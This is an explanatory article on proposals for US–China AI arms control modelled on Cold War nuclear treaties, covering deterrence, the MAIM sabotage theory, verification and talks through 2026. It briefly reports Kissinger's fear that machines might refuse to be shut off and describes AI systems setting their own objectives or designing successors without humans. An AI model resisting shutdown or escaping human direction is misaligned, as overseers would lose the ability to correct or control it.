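# US–China AI arms control modelled on Cold War nuclear diplomacy

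## What Kissinger and Allison proposed in 2023

Under AI arms control, the United States and China would both accept limits on the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence while still competing for the lead. The idea comes from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow built more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them but still agreed on rules that both could accept. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023, Kissinger and Allison argued that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping should begin a private conversation on the subject within weeks.

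Henry Kissinger, then 100 years old, had been national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and had negotiated the first agreement to cap American and Soviet missiles. Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard, wrote a well-known study of the Cuban missile crisis and served in the Pentagon under President Clinton. Neither was a technologist, but they wrote after two years of discussions with leaders of the AI industry. Much of their argument depends on ideas that nuclear strategists worked out around 1960.

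### The nuclear ideas

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses greater than any gain. The threat fails if the attacker can destroy the victim's weapons in a surprise "first strike". Strategists therefore cared most about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after such an attack. The United States spread its warheads over submarines, bombers and land-based missiles so that an enemy who found a way to destroy one force would still face the others. By 1962 American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even if President Kennedy struck first and the strike succeeded.

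Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Neither side then gains by striking first when war looks likely, which strategists call crisis stability. To preserve this stability, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. A country with strong defences might hope to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its rival had left. The rival, knowing this, might fire early to avoid losing its missiles.

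Arms control in the Cold War tradition differs from disarmament, which aims to abolish weapons or cut them deeply. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wrote that retaliatory forces were "something to be enhanced, not degraded", and that two enemies could improve their own security by cooperating to make those forces safer and less prone to accident. Kissinger likewise wrote, in a passage reprinted in Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), that responsible measures should keep retaliatory forces in equilibrium and that both sides should make theirs invulnerable. So when he and Allison used the phrase "arms control" in 2023, they were not asking either country to give up AI, or even to stop trying to win.

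The agreements came slowly. Most of the dates below are from Kissinger and Allison's article. The 1963 entry is based on the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, and the Moscow Treaty entry is based on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

| Year | Accord | Main content | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty; Washington–Moscow hotline | Ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water; direct line between leaders | 18 |
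| 1968 | Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | Pledge by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them | 23 |
| 1972 | SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Limits on missile launchers and on missile defences | 27 |
| 1979 | SALT II | Further limits on launchers | 34 |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Destruction of all ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 42 |
| 1991 | START I | Large cuts in long-range forces | 46 |
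| 2002 | Moscow Treaty | Reduction to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads | 57 |
| 2010 | New START | Further cuts in long-range forces | 65 |

Several of these agreements are no longer in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that no negotiations were under way to replace them. China was never a party to the treaties that capped those two arsenals.

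### How Kissinger came to AI

Kissinger came to artificial intelligence late and almost by accident. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, he recalled nearly skipping a session on the subject at a conference three years earlier. He stayed, and heard the speaker describe a program that was learning the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the world's best players. He afterwards organised informal discussions with people in technology and the humanities, which made him more worried. He hardly mentioned war in the essay. He feared that people would come to rely on machines whose reasoning they could not follow, and he suggested a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national view of AI.

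That commission is the oldest part of the 2023 proposal. Kissinger returned to it after publishing *The Age of AI* (2021) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In a conversation about the book at the Council on Foreign Relations, he called for a national group of leading figures, and for companies to study the implications of what their AI produced.

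Kissinger was already calling AI the new frontier of arms control on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Speaking by video to a forum at Washington National Cathedral, he said that unless the leading powers found ways to limit AI, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". According to Ignatius's newspaper column *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, he wanted Biden to tell Xi that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions on AI-driven warfare, that neither could gain a lasting advantage from it, and that their first principle should therefore be not to fight a high-tech war against each other. Each country would then set up a small institution to inform its leader of the dangers and keep in touch with its counterpart. Ignatius also reported a caution from American officials that China would not discuss limits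 on nuclear weapons until it had reached parity with the United States and Russia.

In May 2023, Kissinger told *The Economist* that great powers like America and China had usually ended up at war, but that this was "not a normal circumstance" because of mutual assured destruction and AI. Bove (2023), reporting on the interview in *Fortune*, also noted his fear that machines might one day refuse to be shut off.

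### The conversation between Biden and Xi

Kissinger and Allison wanted to begin with the United States and China because, they wrote, only those two countries had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. Specialists call these frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. They call the computing power used to train or run a model compute, and measure it in chips or arithmetic operations. Kissinger and Allison thought the American and Chinese lead gave the two governments "a narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, due to meet in San Francisco that November, offered the occasion to start.

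Kissinger and Allison draw on Cold War history to explain why rivals would cooperate. Even while racing for superiority, Washington and Moscow discovered what the article calls "islands of shared interests". Neither wanted other states to get the bomb. Each also had reason to hope that the other kept its weapons from terrorists and rogue officers, so it made sense for each to explain to the other how it guarded its own. *The National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024) gives the example of permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right codes. Once American engineers had invented them, the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had equivalent locks.

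At the meeting, each president was to tell the other:

- how he personally assessed the risks of AI;
- what his country was doing to prevent applications that could prove catastrophic;
- how his country was making sure that its companies did not export risks.

The agenda contains no limits. Kissinger and Allison proposed that the two presidents exchange information, which is easier to agree to and commits neither side to anything. In 2022, Kissinger had wanted Biden to open with a principle, the promise not to fight a high-tech war, but the article contains no such promise.

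To prepare for later rounds of talks, the presidents would appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others who had thought about AI's consequences. Kissinger and Allison modelled this on Track II dialogue, in which experts from two countries talk without formally representing their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981 to distinguish such contacts from official, or "track one", diplomacy. The experts can try out ideas without committing their governments, which can disown any result they dislike.

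The plan has little detail beyond the two-power talks. Scientists from various countries would confer with members of national commissions. Formal negotiations would follow, at first among the countries with advanced AI programmes, to establish an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Kissinger and Allison gave no timetable for these steps and drafted no rule for the negotiators to start from.

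### Restraint at home

Readers usually take four lessons from the article: leaders should talk, the two sides should reach a shared understanding of the dangers, each should exercise restraint on its own, and the arrangement should eventually include other countries. Support for these lessons in the text is very uneven. The leaders' dialogue is the main proposal, and shared understanding is the purpose of both the presidents' exchange and the advisory group. The wider regime gets only the few sentences just described, with the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty as its precedent.

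Unilateral restraint is the least developed of the four. It means that one side adopts a limit without a treaty, often hoping the other will match it. Kissinger and Allison wrote that under MAD each power "learned to limit itself", and they counted both tacit and written constraints as arms control. But they named no AI capability or military use that the United States should forgo to encourage China to do the same.

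Kissinger and Allison's concrete demands for restraint concern American companies. They wanted the president and Congress to create a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. The commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed to train models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, and a requirement that companies stress-test each new model for extreme risks before release. They also wanted every company that trained such models, or had the computing capacity to do so, to set up a group to analyse the human and geopolitical effects of its work. In July 2023 seven companies made a joint safety pledge at the White House, which Kissinger and Allison welcomed as a first step but evidently thought insufficient.

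Rules like these would bind American firms whatever Beijing did, so they are unilateral in a loose sense. But Kissinger and Allison did not present them as a signal to China. They even modelled their commission on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 recommendations, they noted with approval, had spurred American military and intelligence work in the AI rivalry with China.

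### What they conceded and what they rejected

Kissinger and Allison wrote that history is not a cookbook. They described the differences between AI and nuclear weapons as "at least as significant as the similarities" and named three of them.

Governments made nuclear weapons, but private companies are building AI and are far ahead of any government effort. Firms in fierce competition will give too little weight to the national interest, which is why so much of the article concerns domestic rules. AI is also digital, so its development and deployment are much harder to observe than warheads and enrichment plants, which an inspector or a satellite can count. The superpowers accepted constraints on nuclear weapons where they could verify them.

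The third difference is speed, which makes nuclear arms control an awkward precedent. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the first treaty in the table above, and forty-two before the superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Kissinger and Allison thought AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. They argued that restraints had to come before governments built AI into their security systems and before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years, by 2028. This urgency helps explain why they wanted the presidents to talk at once, before the United States had settled its own rules.

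Kissinger and Allison were more critical of three proposals then in circulation: the businessman Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governmental body to control it. They argued that these repeated ideas that had failed in the nuclear era, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. No great power, they said, had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan in 1946 to place atomic weapons under a United Nations authority, and Britain and France built their own bombs even though the United States had promised to protect them.

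This argument has some force against a ban or a world authority, but less against a pause. A state gives up far less sovereignty by pausing for six months than by handing its weapons to the United Nations, and a pause that Washington and Beijing agreed on and could check would be arms control by Kissinger and Allison's own definition. Their distrust of global bodies also does not extend to the agency they ultimately hoped for. They did not explain the difference, but it is presumably that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects programmes that states continue to own.

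### First reactions

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24* summarised the article directly after an item on how the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chip sales to China that same month. The summary covered the private meeting, the scientists' group and the international agency, but left out the national commission and the mandatory safeguards.

The sharpest early objection was based on the chip controls. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), an Australian commentary of 16 November, distinguished two meanings of containment: keeping a technology from a rival, as the controls do, and keeping the technology from causing harm, which requires China's help. It concluded that persuading Beijing to build a system against the spread of dangerous AI, while Washington ran another that treated China as the danger, "seems an unlikely proposition".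 Kissinger and Allison had not mentioned the controls, though they did note that China lagged in making advanced semiconductors. Other critics objected more to China as a partner than to the plan. The Washington Times (2023) reported warnings that Biden must not trust China to keep any deal.

On 15 November 2023, at Woodside near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI risk and safety. The article's influence on this agreement is unclear. The agenda also covered military communications and narcotics, and few details of the AI talks were available, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Kissinger died two weeks after the meeting. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which an Arab News commentary called their first substantive joint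 statement on the security risks of AI.

Allison continued to make the case, but with less confidence in parts of it. In 2024 he still told sceptics of talks with China to consult the history of the Cold War, but he said the differences between AI and nuclear weapons had become "more salient than the similarities". He also doubted that the US government could restrain its own companies. Without a major catastrophe, he expected it to have no more success in limiting AI over the next decade than it had had in limiting social media over the previous one.

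## Whether AI resembles nuclear weapons enough for the model to apply

Six features of the Cold War rivalry helped Washington and Moscow agree on limits. Each could destroy the other, whoever struck first. Their forces were roughly equal by the time they signed the first missile treaties, and satellites let each count the other's silos, submarines and bombers. Only two governments had to agree, those governments owned the weapons, and their diplomats had decades to negotiate. Kissinger and Allison conceded that AI differs in ownership, visibility and speed, but they said much less about mutual vulnerability and parity.

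Arms control agreements were rare even under good conditions. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* examines past attempts and finds that limits most often hold for weapons of little military value. Governments have widely denounced chemical weapons, while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. States that hold back usually do so because they fear a rival will respond in kind, and it makes little difference whether the agreement is legally binding. Limits on AI are therefore less likely to hold, because the US and China both expect it to be extremely valuable. Much depends on whether each has reason to fear the other's response if it races ahead.

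### The first strike and the forty survivors

In a nuclear rivalry, that fear depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. Suppose a country keeps 1,000 missiles in underground silos. Its enemy fires two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. On average, 40 missiles survive. If each can destroy a city, no sane leader would order the attack.

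If the attacker also has a missile defence that stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles, only four of the 40 get through. Losing four cities would still be a catastrophe, but a leader convinced that war was coming anyway might accept it rather than risk waiting. If the other side fired all 1,000 of its missiles first, 100 would get through the same defence.

| Missiles that reach their targets | No defence | Defence that stops 90% |
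|---|---|---|
| The country fires before the attack destroys its silos | 1,000 | 100 |
| The country waits, then fires what has survived | 40 | 4 |

The country facing this defence can also calculate that it would hit its enemy with 100 missiles if it fired now but only four if it waited, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire at the first sign of an attack, even a false one. Without the defence, it would still lose most of its missiles by waiting, but the remaining 40 would be enough to deter its enemy. It could therefore wait, and crisis stability depends on both sides being able to do so.

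The 1972 ABM Treaty left the two superpowers with almost no defence against ballistic missiles. It barred each from defending its whole territory and allowed it to protect only two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. Defending a silo field worried the other side less than defending cities would have, because it helps missiles survive a first strike but does not shield the population from retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre point out that each government relied on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

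### Whether AI could expose the surviving weapons

AI could raise the 80 per cent chance of a kill in this example. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive because the enemy cannot find them, and software that combined satellite, sonar and other readings fast enough might find them. If the chance of a kill rose to 95 per cent, two or three missiles would survive instead of 40. With the same defence, the attacker would then have a better than three-in-four chance of suffering no retaliation. China's nuclear force is smaller than America's, and smaller arsenals have less margin. A country with 100 silos would have only four missiles left after the original attack, even before the defence intercepted any.

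The political scientist James Fearon writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them together. Without test data, even a very capable AI system could not estimate with any confidence how likely the plan was to work.

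The defender also has inexpensive countermeasures. It can build decoys, move its forces at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Fearon cites a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He considers a near-perfect missile defence even less likely, since an enemy could use missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggle bombs in without missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can stop.

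Fearon makes a strong case that AI is unlikely to make a government confident enough to launch a premeditated first strike. But he concedes that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against current forces, and that in a crisis two frightened governments might then each suspect the other of preparing one. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its submarines could be detected would still have a reason to fire early. Washington and Beijing therefore have a motive to keep each other's retaliatory forces safe, as Schelling recommended in 1960, whatever they decide about AI. The 2024 Lima statement responded to a separate danger, the use of AI in the systems that warn of an attack and order a launch.

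### What in AI could play the part of the forty

Missiles that survive a first strike matter because they can still ruin the attacker. In an AI race, the equivalent of a first strike would be one country pulling so far ahead that its rival could never recover. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the loser could still use to retaliate.

If China or the United States lost the AI race, it would still have its nuclear weapons. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a minuscule economy but is quite secure against invasion. On this view, the loser could still deter an attack on its existence, so Washington and Beijing would have less reason to race in a panic. But no one would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a stolen AI model or a slow loss of economic influence, and these may be the more likely consequences of falling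 behind.

An AI industry that can absorb an attack and keep working might also stabilise the US–China rivalry. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to AI-enabled weapons as it approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A country with spare data centres and no single point of failure gives its rival less to gain from sabotage. This is deterrence by denial, whereas nuclear missiles deter by threatening retaliation. A rival that could easily cripple a leader's research might still try. As Mueller notes, denial works only if the attack costs something, and some attacks on AI cost very little.

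The most widely debated candidate is the power to sabotage the leader before it gets too far ahead.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, Kissinger's co-author on *The Age of AI*, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They predicted that states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that sought it. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an echo of MAD.

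The argument concerns superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust promises of good behaviour, so they would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. The threats would start with cyberattacks and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Major powers with these means would deter one another, and no treaty would be needed at the start.

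Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of MAIM and explain how far it resembles MAD. MAD relies on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state acts pre-emptively when it sees a dangerous project. They argue that MAIM therefore needs no second-strike capability. A government need not even prove who carried out an act of sabotage, because the chance of losing the project is enough to deter.

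MAIM resembles the ABM Treaty in one respect. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. A data centre that a rival could disable would reassure that rival, as undefended cities reassured Moscow. But with missiles, deterrence held because both sides could safely wait. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may lose its chance to act, which resembles the pressure to strike early that the ABM Treaty reduced.

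### The objections to sabotage as a deterrent

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research institute RAND, criticised the theory soon after it appeared. They worried, among other things, that a government with poor intelligence about a rival's progress would attack too early. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, also argues that reliable observation is harder than the theory's inventors acknowledge. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what the model inside has learned.

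Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that security at most AI companies is so lax that foreign spies can learn a good deal, and that governments could add inspections later. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not make the threat more reliable, because a government that misjudges its rival's progress may still strike unnecessarily or fail to strike in time.

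Deterrence also requires rivals to have some idea of which act will bring punishment. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, whereas AI projects grow gradually. Delaney's review of this debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, describes how the leader could add computing power slowly enough that no single step would justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. They add that vague lines can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat.

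The comparison is limited because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, while a company could hand its research over to AI gradually and in private. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks recursion might finish in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would probably take months to years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to set the line at an earlier stage of development, when the danger is less obvious and the case for sabotage is weaker.

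The RAND critics' most damaging objection is that a sabotaged country loses only its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. It can win only if it races and escapes sabotage, so unless sabotage brings some further loss, racing is the better choice even if the attack is very likely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence does not have this flaw, because the aggressor loses cities that it would have kept by staying at peace.

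Hendrycks and Khoja do name further drawbacks. Protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows research, and a country that continues after repeated warnings gives its rivals grounds for harsher measures. Nobody knows how serious these drawbacks would be. The most serious would be war, and the possibility of war is itself an objection to the theory. Hendrycks and Khoja also set a lower standard for success than the critics do. They would count it as a success if threats pushed a rival towards safer methods, or held off the most dangerous projects for some years while governments learned to verify an agreement.

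Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that disabling it is self-defence. Even if they are right, the country under attack may not agree. Delaney observes that AI data centres also support a country's economy and armed forces, so a strike could look more hostile than the attacker intended. Mueller expects governments to avoid large attacks on a nuclear power for this reason. He finds small, deniable attacks harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish, and any of them could escalate. China may not want to attack. It could let American companies reach AGI first, copy or steal what they learned, and try to put it to better use.

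Delaney breaks the theory into three steps and gives each a probability, taking the United States as the leader. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 per cent), the second is that China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (about 60 per cent), and the third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent). Together these give about a one-in-four chance that the theory correctly describes what will happen. The probabilities are one analyst's judgement, but the theory needs all three steps to hold. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, without threats of preventive war. That is closer to Cold War arms control, although it requires more from two governments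 that distrust each other.

### How far China trails

The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles only after the Soviet force had caught up. A country that is well behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it there, and the leader has little reason to give up its advantage.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI depends on what one measures. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney and Peter Wildeford, both critics of MAIM, thought the two countries' capabilities were probably only months apart. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave some evidence for this in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that R1 could compete with the best American systems on many tasks at a far lower cost. They also think DeepSeek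 almost certainly trained it on the outputs of Western models, a method better suited to following a leader than to overtaking one. Public comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the real gap may be different.

Dodge and Hochberg say that China is behind the United States both in developing the most capable models and in making the chips to run them. Delaney adds that a shortage of compute might hold China back even if it had the same models.

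Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, nevertheless expect rough parity. They doubt that either country will lead for long enough, or be sure enough of its lead, to attempt anything drastic. Hendrycks and Khoja think a lead of a few months could be decisive if the leader's AI systems began to improve themselves, because the gap would then widen quickly. The same lead could therefore amount to rough parity or a decisive advantage, depending on whether that happens. Nuclear negotiators did not have this problem, because a lead in missiles did not itself produce more missiles.

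Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing favours international rules because China is behind the United States. They argue that China would use an agreement to slow the United States while secretly violating its terms. Any country that is behind would plausibly want to slow the leader. But a limit that both sides could check would also stop the follower from catching up, so the argument depends almost entirely on China cheating.

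### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Dodge and Hochberg argue that treating AI as a class of weapons is a "category error". They say one model can draft legal documents, write fraudulent emails and help a biologist design proteins in a single day, and an inspector would find nothing changed. (They also say that Claude, an American AI model, wrote most of the part of the article that makes this argument.) Arms control traditionally involves counting weapons and capping their number, and Dodge and Hochberg see nothing in AI to count.

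Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear technology, like AI, is "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian and military applications, but that it occupies a small and visible part of the economy. Inspectors can visit a power reactor without learning much about the host country's tanks or aircraft. AI is used throughout civilian industry and the armed forces, and its uses in each look much the same. An inspector who saw enough to confirm that a country was complying would also see commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI therefore falls into a "dead zone" for arms control.

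Lamberth and Scharre accept that AI resembles electricity more than a missile, and that a ban on all military AI is unworkable. They compare such a ban to a nineteenth-century promise not to industrialise. But governments of that period tried to regulate particular uses of general technologies, namely poison gas, submarines and aircraft, rather than ban chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

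The results were mixed. Before the First World War, states banned gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany did not technically break the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany spared each other's cities until August 1940, when German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a simple ban on a weapon usually works better than a rule permitting it in some circumstances. The ban on lasers designed to blind people, which has held so far, defines the weapon by its purpose rather than by its power or other technical features.

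Some military uses of AI could fit this pattern. If governments feared swarms of small drones that choose their own human targets, they could ban all small armed drones, including those without AI, because an observer can see a drone's size and payload but not its software. They could also agree on how robotic ships must behave near other vessels. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic, but they similarly conclude that leading states and companies could require military AI systems to carry hardware or markings that distinguish them from civilian ones.

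So the objection is much stronger against a limit on AI in general than against limits on particular uses. Such limits still leave two gaps. Outsiders cannot observe some dangerous uses, and Lamberth and Scharre cite AI in nuclear command as an example. Rules about weapons also do little about the frontier models that Kissinger and Allison wanted companies to test, whose danger comes from how many things they can do. For these models, Lamberth and Scharre suggest focusing on compute. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that governments can count or control. But a trained model needs far less compute to run and is easy to copy, so this method works best before training is complete.

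Dodge and Hochberg would still reject all of this because they expect China to cheat, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips unilaterally. Yet they also report smuggling charges in Singapore and Chinese organisations renting restricted chips through cloud services. If such evasion makes a treaty unworkable, it weakens export controls too. Lamberth and Scharre are more forgiving of violations and think that even an agreement some parties break can make the world safer than no agreement.

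### Two holders, private owners and little time

The Cold War treaties needed only two signatures. The United States and China have a similar position at the frontier of AI, but what they build soon spreads. Lamberth and Scharre record that open versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Companies including Microsoft and Tencent added DeepSeek R1 to their services within days or weeks of its release, according to Dodge and Hochberg. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that much of AI is easy to replicate once someone has done the expensive early work, which was never true of nuclear weapons. A two-power deal could slow the creation of new capabilities, but it would not by itself control those already in circulation. Washington and Beijing may still share an interest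 in keeping the most dangerous ones from terrorists, as the superpowers did in non-proliferation.

Ownership of AI is even less like the nuclear case, as Kissinger and Allison conceded. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that the leading AI companies can alter global security faster than states can write rules. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of the American company Anthropic, which disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. The company, rather than a government, had built the model and decided which defenders would get it first.

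Governments still have some power over privately owned AI companies. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. Washington can evidently make a company comply at short notice, but it would need much steadier control to promise Beijing that every American laboratory would keep to an agreement for years. Beijing could make such a promise more easily because China's AI industry is more centrally controlled.

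Time is the scarcest of the six. The nuclear treaties took decades, and earlier arms control was no quicker. Lamberth and Scharre report that the great powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on new weapons, with modest results. AI models have gone through several generations in the three years since Kissinger and Allison wrote. But moving early has an advantage, because states have managed to ban some weapons, such as blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed, before their armed forces came to depend on them. They have the same chance with some military uses of AI, though it will shrink as armies adopt them.

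### Which parts of the model carry over

| Condition | US–Soviet nuclear rivalry | US–China AI rivalry | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual vulnerability | Both could retaliate after a first strike | Nuclear weapons still provide it; sabotage is a poor substitute | Disputed |
| Rough parity | Established before the first missile treaties | Models are probably months apart; China also trails in chips | Disputed |
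| Countable arms | Silos, submarines and bombers | Chips and some weapons, but not a model's abilities | In part |
| Two dominant holders | Yes | Yes at the frontier, but copies spread | In part |
| State ownership | Complete | Companies own the leading models | No |
| Time | Decades | Probably years at most | No |

Both disputes depend on whether a small lead in AI can become permanent dominance. If it can, neither government will want to stop while it is behind, and each will be tempted to sabotage the other. Otherwise, nuclear weapons will keep protecting whichever country falls behind, and a gap of a few months is close enough to parity for negotiations. Without settling that question, Washington and Beijing can still agree to leave each other's retaliatory forces alone and to ban particular military uses of AI that both can define and neither yet relies on.

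## Getting the two governments to talk

American and Soviet leaders took more than two years to arrange their first talks on limiting missiles. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. The two governments agreed a year later to negotiate, but Johnson called the talks off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The delegations met in Helsinki in November 1969 and took another two and a half years to finish SALT I and the ABM Treaty.

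Washington and Beijing arranged their first session on AI in six months. They have found it harder to keep the talks going.

| Date | Place | Who led | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | White House and State Department officials; Chinese foreign ministry | Exchange of views, with no second session |
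| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start new talks |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | American proposal for an alert system |
| 24 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | By Bessent's account, agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions |

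### Woodside and Geneva

The American and Chinese governments each published a readout, or official summary, of the Woodside summit. Both readouts recorded the agreement to hold talks on AI. The Chinese one also recorded Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions harmed China's legitimate interests. The two governments were therefore in dispute over chips before their officials met to discuss AI safety.

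At the Geneva session, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Afterwards the White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had taken a stern position on American restrictions against China's AI industry. The two governments held no second session before Biden left office in January 2025.

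### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The talks revived in the spring of 2026, soon after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos Preview model could do. Banks and other companies rushed to fix the software flaws it had exposed, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use such a model to disrupt the financial system. On 14 May, during Trump's state visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. He said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reported the interview for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* and gave Mythos as the background.

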